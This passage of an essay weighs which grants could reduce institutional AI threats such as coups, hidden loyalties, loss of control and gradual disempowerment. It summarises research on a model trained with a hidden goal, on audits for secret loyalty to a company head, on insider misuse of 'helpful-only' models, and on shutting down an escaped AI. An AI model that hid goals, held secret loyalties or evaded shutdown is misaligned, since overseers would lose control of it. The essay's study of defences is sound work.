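With 20 pairs, an unbiased foundation would choose the convenient project about ten times, and would have only about a 2% chance of choosing it 15 or more times. The comparison should include the cost of supervision, because obscure projects take more staff time and a preference based on that difference isn't prejudice.

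This test would miss bias in the scores themselves. Staff who find pandemics easier to imagine may overestimate what pandemic grants achieve, and the pairs would still look fair. A funder could have people who don't choose the grants make the estimates, then compare those estimates with results some years later. If convenient projects regularly did worse than predicted and inconvenient ones did better, the scores were probably biased. However, results are hardest to observe for the institutional projects that critics care about most.

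Funders can also decide in advance when they would stop favouring a tractable threat. A bio-defence funder might write down that she will move money to another threat once total spending reaches a set amount, or once the latest round of filters reduces infections by less than a set amount. If she reaches that point and keeps funding the same threat, she needs a new reason to do so.

Outsiders can apply a rougher check without seeing any scores if the funder says how important and neglected she thinks each threat is. They can work out how much more tractable pandemics would have to be than the institutional threat to justify her grants. A factor of 20 is plausible. If the factor is several thousand, she would have to show why Kwa's range doesn't apply, most likely by arguing that nobody has a workable plan against the institutional threat.

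## Whether there is anything to fund against institutional threats

A donor who decides that institutional threats are large and neglected still has to find something to fund. She can buy filters this month to clean the air in a school, but no comparable product makes a ministry more honest or a judge braver, and funding reform may produce only new paperwork. Matt Andrews, who studies foreign aid, argued in *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development* (2013) that governments often pass the laws donors ask for and then carry on much as before.

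She would also struggle to find out whether her money had helped. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Andrew Little and Anne Meng, 2024) compared expert ratings of democracy with facts anyone can check, such as how often rulers lose elections. The ratings show democracy declining around the world in recent years, but the checkable facts show little change. If political scientists can't agree on whether democracy has declined, a foundation has little hope of proving that its grant slowed any decline.

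Money can do political damage even when it pays for something routine and useful. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave about $350 million to a non-profit that helped American election offices with ballot equipment, temporary staff and protective gear during the pandemic. Many Republicans accused them of trying to help the Democrats win. In *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?*, Apoorva Lal and Daniel Thompson (2024) found little sign that the money had done so, but more than twenty states had already banned or restricted private money for elections. Although the gift was concrete and apparently fair, election offices ended up with fewer places to turn for help.

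These are good reasons to doubt any grant that promises "better institutions", but they are weaker against a narrow project, such as checking whether a particular AI secretly obeys its maker's chief executive. Such a project can overcome these doubts if the donor knows what she is paying for, can explain how it would reduce the threat, can check progress early enough to change course, and can limit the harm if it goes wrong.

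### Audits against hidden loyalties

Auditors can practise finding a hidden loyalty before anyone plants a real one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a similar exercise, in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could message the model but not inspect its internals or training data, failed. The hidden goal was to exploit errors in the training process, but a donor could fund the same exercise using a model trained to be secretly loyal to a fictional president.

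The donor could then track the share of planted loyalties that auditors find at each level of access. A real plotter would probably hide a loyalty better than a researcher running an exercise, so auditors who found 90% of the planted ones might find far fewer real ones. Even so, a regulator could use the results to decide what access to demand. An auditor who can only chat with the model may certify that it has no hidden loyalties on very little evidence, and a false certificate could be worse than none if an army relied on it.

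Forethought points out that several defences against coups also make an AI takeover harder, including audits, openness about what models can do, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and security against insiders who tamper with training. A donor can therefore fund work such as audits without deciding which danger is worse.

Rules would cost even less to develop. A few lawyers and engineers could draft a procurement contract requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders and the government to buy from several independent suppliers. Companies could also change which models they keep in-house. Some keep a "helpful-only" version, which refuses nothing, for testing and internal work, and an insider with access could use it to help stage a coup. In a discussion of Forethought's report, one reader suggested training models so that no such version ever exists. Another participant thought this was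 feasible if companies made special versions for particular tests and deleted them afterwards.

A donor can check whether a company deletes the model or a ministry signs the contract, but can't force either to act. Another reader of the report thought governments might be easy to persuade. That seems most likely while politicians don't know who will be in office when loyal AI systems arrive. A president who already wants personal control of them would be much harder to persuade.

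### Plans for losing control

If an AI escapes human control, somebody has to decide what to switch off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that researchers have concentrated on preventing such an incident and have said little about how to respond to one. He proposes two kinds of response:

- *Escalating measures* are for an AI that is working against people. Officials start by isolating particular systems, then cut networks and deny the AI computing power, and as a last resort shut down power and production. They keep each measure in place until they are sure the threat is gone.
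- *Circuit-breakers* are for accidents in which nobody, human or AI, intends harm, such as many AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow. They work automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast.

He also wants to prepare society in advance. Robots could be built to stop working unless hardware inside them regularly received authorisation from systems under human control. Power stations could keep a physical off switch that no hacker could bypass. Stocks of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly, and so make leaders more willing to order one. As in Buterin's case for bio-defence, an AI that expected a shutdown might be deterred from trying to take over.

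Gruetzemacher calls this preparation "highly tractable", mainly because it doesn't require anyone to slow AI down or solve alignment. He believes that companies and governments could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. But he also writes that a serious programme would need large resources and that it is unclear which organisations could run it. He has shown that the work has fewer obvious obstacles than a pause in AI development, but not that a given sum would reduce the danger by much.

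A donor could start by funding the planning, which is cheap. Founders Pledge's grant to the Center for a New American Security pays for research on how officials could recognise an early warning incident and work with companies to contain it. Later grants could pay for drills, which have measurable results, such as how long it takes to reach the person with authority to shut down a data centre and whether a nearby hospital keeps its power.

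The plans work much less well against gradual disempowerment, although Gruetzemacher counts it as an accidental loss of control. In the version Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", institutions come to depend on AI and their staff forget how to do the work. A circuit-breaker needs a sudden event to trigger it, and this threat may never produce one. Shutting off the AI in a tax office that has run on it for fifteen years would also leave nobody able to collect taxes. Drills could help if they made staff do the work by hand for a week each year, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

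The robot authorisations could backfire, because whoever controlled them could disable every robot that disobeyed him. That is close to the one-person control that Forethought fears. Splitting the keys between several institutions, as Buterin proposed for AI chips, would reduce this danger, and a funder could make the split a condition of the grant.

### Tools for public reasoning

Community Notes, which Buterin admires, is the most thoroughly studied tool of its kind. A correction appears only if users who normally disagree approve of it, so one political side can't get its corrections published by numbers alone.

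*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no significant reduction in engagement, probably because notes appeared after most of the spreading had happened. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed individual posts and found that once a note appeared, reposts fell by nearly half compared with similar posts. Both findings can be true, since a note can sharply reduce later reposts but appear too late to affect most of a post's spread. Most proposed notes never appear, because too few people from opposing sides rate them as helpful.

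A donor could pay researchers to make notes faster and to test whether AI-run accounts can fake the agreement that the system looks for. A few million dollars would fund a lot of this work, and the researchers could measure the results within weeks. But any benefit would depend on the platform's owner, who can change the software or switch it off. That makes the tool a weak defence against a few people controlling what everyone reads.

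Prediction markets have a respectable record on questions that will soon be settled. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) had psychologists bet on whether other teams would be able to repeat published findings, and the market was right about 29 of 41 studies. But few traders would lock up their money for ten years to bet on whether parliaments will still control their governments, and they could disagree about what the question meant. Markets also earn fees, so donors should probably pay only for questions that commercial exchanges neglect. Whoever pays for it, a forecast reduces a threat only if someone with power acts on it.

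### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts, debate and recommend a policy. The best-known success is Ireland's. From late 2016, 99 citizens and a judge discussed the country's near-total ban on abortion over five weekends, and 64% of the members supported legal abortion for any reason in early pregnancy. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to lift the ban.

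In 2011 the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies paid for We the Citizens, in which Irish political scientists tried out an assembly on a small scale. The government set up a constitutional convention the next year and the full assembly in 2016. The governing parties had promised a convention before the trial took place, so the foundation probably influenced the convention's design more than the decision to hold one. Still, it paid for something specific, learned whether it worked, and saw the state adopt a version of it within a few years.

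Other assemblies have achieved less. In British Columbia, 160 citizens recommended a new voting system in 2004. It won 57.7% of the vote in a referendum, but the government had required 60%. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. An assembly that politicians ignore may leave people more cynical than having no assembly.

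AI companies have tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. A model trained on the resulting principles was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own, and showed less bias. This is encouraging evidence that the public can write such principles, but the exercise gave the public no lasting power over Anthropic, which remained free to ignore the answers.

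Citizens' assemblies would also lose influence during gradual disempowerment, because governments that stop needing their citizens will have less reason to take their advice. Assemblies are more useful early, while politicians still listen, for decisions that will be hard to reverse, such as whether the police may use robots that can't refuse an order. A national assembly costs a few million dollars, and a donor can check whether its members understood the subject and whether the government answered each recommendation. The donor should let people from opposing parties choose the experts, since an AI company that funded the assembly and picked the speakers would in effect be paying for a public endorsement.

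### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among their remedies for gradual disempowerment. They suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the number of corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. They hope such figures would reveal dangerous feedback early. A statistical office or university could collect many of them for a few million dollars a year.

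It would be easy to collect misleading figures. If a government promises that people will make at least 80% of its decisions, an official can meet the target by clicking "approve" on whatever the AI recommends. A better test would add some wrong recommendations to the official's queue and count how many she catches. Researchers could repeat it every year in the same offices, and a falling score would be fairly direct evidence that people were losing the ability to overrule the AI. The test would cost little because it needs only a ministry's permission and some harmless errors.

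Measurement alone can't settle which losses of influence matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that any score depends on judgements about whose interests count and which kinds of influence are important. The same score could describe both a society where everybody has a little influence and one where a few people have a lot. Researchers would do better to publish several measures than to combine them into one.

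Individual users are easier to study than societies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, and distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could be connected. If teams of people and AI produce work that doesn't reflect human values, but win business because they are faster, the economy could drift away from those values even with a person on every team. A funder shouldn't measure that drift by counting unhealthy chatbot conversations, though it would be tempting because companies already have the conversations.

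The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* is the most developed attempt to measure how well a whole country could cope with AI. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt methods that governments already use for natural disasters. They first define what they want to know, then choose things they can observe as stand-ins for it:

| What they assess | Example for biological and chemical attacks | Example for cyberattacks |
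|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerability*, or background conditions that make harm more likely | Hospital beds per person | Reliance on digital services |
| *Coping capacity*, or the means to respond and recover straight away | Stocks of medicine | Number of security professionals |
| *Adaptive capacity*, or longer-term policies that reduce the danger | Screening of DNA orders | Security rules for critical infrastructure |

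Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data and found specific weaknesses. Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, and the country had no rule requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But they had no comparable results from other countries and hadn't defined how much resilience would be enough, so they couldn't say whether Australia was well prepared overall.

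Some of their stand-ins show how easily researchers can end up measuring what they have data on instead of what they need to know. To estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals, they used the number of Australians who write software on the website GitHub, 1.8 million, most of whom surely don't work in security. For one item, they report a grade of B-minus from Claude, an AI model. They present this work as a first trial and say that others should replace the indicators with better ones.

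Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI among the threats they assessed, but left it out because nobody had defined it well enough to assess a country's readiness for it. They chose cyberattacks and biological and chemical attacks partly because AI companies already used those categories in their safety policies. They treat the quality of a country's democracy only as a background condition that affects its vulnerability to attacks. A government that relied on their scores could therefore strengthen its defences against these attacks without checking whether its own officials could still overrule its software.

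Even a mature index can mislead. For biological threats, the Australian trial relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, which in October 2019 ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries. Both then fared terribly in the COVID-19 pandemic. The index was still informative, because Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found in *BMJ Global Health* that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after allowing for age and under-reporting. But it was better at recording countries' resources and plans than at predicting whether their leaders would use them.

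Measurements would help only if people could do something about a bad result. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round the rules as the forbidden uses of AI become more valuable. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, proposes a "token tax" on the units of text that models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reason to care about citizens. (The paper's claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong.) A token tax could pay for a decent income for everyone, but it wouldn't restore the leverage that citizens have as workers and taxpayers. A donor can pay economists to design the tax, but getting it passed would then be an ordinary political fight against rich companies.

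### Whether research is worth buying first

These measurements are all research, which some people think is the wrong thing to fund. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens (2025) argues that gradual disempowerment is one of several dangers that would remain even if AI did what its users wanted. Most research addresses only one of these dangers, and failure on any of them could be catastrophic. He compares them to philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and he doesn't expect another ten years to be enough.

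Dickens considers relying on human-level AI to do the research, or steering a superintelligence towards solving the problems. Both plans need AI that is good at philosophy, and he doubts that anyone knows how to train it, since people can't reliably judge which of two great philosophers is better. On balance, he favours pausing the most advanced AI development until people know how to solve the problems. He has doubts about this too, because a pause might be unachievable and people might not spend the extra time on questions they don't care about.

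His comparison with philosophy fits some of his examples, such as the fear that humanity will settle on the wrong moral values, much better than others. It fits secret loyalties less well, because auditors don't need a theory of justice to find one. One reader of *We won’t solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, another version of the essay, objected that most of the problems on his list look soluble, but thought that influencing the future distribution of power really was hard and "requires campaigns".

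Both men would still have something to fund. A pause would need treaties, ways to verify compliance, and public support, and donors can fund work on each. Dickens's argument is therefore a reason to spend less on open-ended research and more on advocacy, not to give up on institutional threats. It also suggests judging research grants by whether the results could affect policy soon enough. A study of whether officials can still catch an AI's mistakes could change a law within two years. An inquiry into what human influence ultimately means probably couldn't, so it is a poor choice for a donor who expects transformative AI within a decade.

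### How biosecurity acquired projects to fund

Biosecurity looks full of fundable projects today partly because earlier donors paid for much less concrete work. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a programme on bioterrorism in 2000, a year before the anthrax letter attacks in the United States. It funded *Synthetic Genomics* (2007), by Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, which compared ways to prevent the misuse of made-to-order DNA, including having companies screen their orders. In 2009 several large companies agreed on a common screening procedure, and in 2010 the US government published guidance on screening.

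Some companies were already screening orders before the 2007 report. The report helped turn a vague worry about dangerous biology into a short list of policies that officials and companies could argue about. A donor today can pay engineers to improve the screening software, which is about as legible as a grant can be. The official guidance came ten years after Sloan's first grants. Some countries still don't require screening, as the Australian trial showed.

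Later donors continued to fund people and ideas before there were products. Open Philanthropy gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2017, largely for policy research and training new specialists. It also helped fund the Global Health Security Index, so funders in this field paid for measurement early on. In 2021 researchers published a paper proposing the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would search for unfamiliar germs by reading all the genetic material in samples such as sewage. It has since become a working pilot project.

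This history weakens the objection that there is nothing to fund against institutional threats, since a field can lack projects only because nobody has paid to develop them. But biosecurity had advantages that money didn't create. Doctors had been making vaccines for two centuries, and every rich country had public health agencies. After the anthrax letters, Congress set aside $5.6 billion in 2004 for Project BioShield to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks, which gave inventors a customer with far more money than any foundation.

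Biosecurity donors also faced few opponents. No large company or political party wants more pandemics, but a weaker court or a more obedient army always benefits someone. Work on AI and power could build on existing professions, including auditing, election monitoring and constitutional law. It would still meet more resistance than DNA screening did, and that resistance could come from the government whose help it needed.

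### Grants that ask for less in advance

A funder who finds institutional projects hard to specify can try *regranting*, which means giving budgets to several people with different knowledge and letting each of them make grants on their own judgement. A former judge might see the point of a project that a foundation's staff couldn't defend to their board. The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a large scale in 2022, but the cryptocurrency exchange that supplied its money collapsed that November, before anyone could learn much about the results. Manifund, a platform that Austin Chen co-founded, started its own programme in 2023. Its regrantors were early supporters of Timaeus, a group that studies how AI models change during training.

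That is a promising example, but Timaeus does technical research, which the regrantors already understood. Regranting widens the search only if the regrantors differ from the staff they replace. If a fund gives budgets to ten AI researchers, they will probably find more AI research to support, and some of the grants may go to their friends.

The record for small, quick grants is better documented, though it comes from pandemic defence. Fast Grants, which started in April 2020, funded scientists' work on Covid and promised most applicants an answer within 48 hours. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants*, by its founders (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021), reports that 64% of recipients who answered a survey said the work wouldn't have happened without the money. Recipients have reason to speak well of a grant, however, and the applicants were mostly established scientists whose past work an evaluator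 could check quickly, which wouldn't be true of a new group with an idea about parliaments.

A funder can also stop asking for predictable results. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two groups of accomplished biologists. One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for years and tolerates early failure. The other had government grants for shorter, more closely defined projects. The Hughes scientists published far more highly cited papers and more that flopped. The researchers tried hard to match the two groups, but the institute chooses its scientists carefully and may have spotted talent that the comparison missed.

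New Zealand's Health Research Council goes further with its Explorer Grants, which it has awarded by lottery since 2013. Assessors check only that each idea is workable and could be transformative, and the council then picks at random from those that pass. A lottery removes the advantage of a familiar name or a polished application. It doesn't show which ideas are good, and there is no strong evidence yet that it finds better ones.

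A funder and a team could also agree on the measure of success after the award. The funder approves a team and a question, the team spends three months in a ministry, and the two sides then write down what would count as progress by the end of the year. They can base the test on what the team has found, which they couldn't have done at the application stage. Nobody seems to have compared this with ordinary grants. A team that helps to choose its own test may choose an easy one, so an outsider should approve the test before the work continues.

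Small grants make these experiments affordable. Suppose a funder makes 20 exploratory grants of $100,000, and each has a 5% chance of producing a project worth expanding. For $2 million, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one such project, and she should expect to explain around 19 failures. Relaxing the application form will change very little at foundations that aren't willing to explain that many failures.

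### Which projects meet the objection

The amounts below are rough guesses at what each project could usefully spend in a year, based on the cost of staff and of similar work.

| Project | Useful yearly spending | Early sign of progress | Does it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Tens of millions of dollars | Auditors find more planted loyalties | Yes, if companies give auditors access |
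| Rules for military and government AI | A few million | Officials put them in contracts | Mostly, while governments are willing |
| Planning for loss of control | Under $20 million for plans and drills, far more for equipment | Faster shutdowns with less damage | Yes for sudden incidents, barely for slow ones |
| Tests of whether officials can overrule AI | A few million | Repeated scores from the same offices | Yes, as a way to learn |
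| Societal Capacity Assessment Framework | A few million | Scores predict harm in later incidents | Not yet, because it omits institutional threats |
| Community Notes and similar tools | A few million | Corrections appear sooner | Partly, since platform owners can switch them off |
| Prediction markets | A few million | Accurate forecasts that officials use | Only for questions with clear, early answers |
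| Citizens' assemblies | A few million each | The government answers each recommendation | Partly, since the government can ignore them |
| Token tax | A few million for design, far more for a campaign | Legislators propose and pass it | No: it is political and doesn't restore leverage |

Audits come out best because they have a defined product, a test they can fail, and value against more than one takeover route. There is therefore work to fund against power grabs, at least up to some tens of millions of dollars a year. Of the options in the table, only equipment for shutdowns and recovery could absorb a billion dollars soon, so a very large foundation could fund all the promising institutional work and still have most of its money left for vaccines and air filters.

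The objection is much stronger for gradual disempowerment. A donor can pay to detect it, preserve some human skills and give the public an early say, but none of these gives a government a lasting reason to serve people whose work it no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has convincingly described how very capable AI could run much of society while people kept real influence over it. Until somebody does, a donor who wants to stop gradual disempowerment, rather than detect or slow it, can fund only exploratory research and political campaigns.
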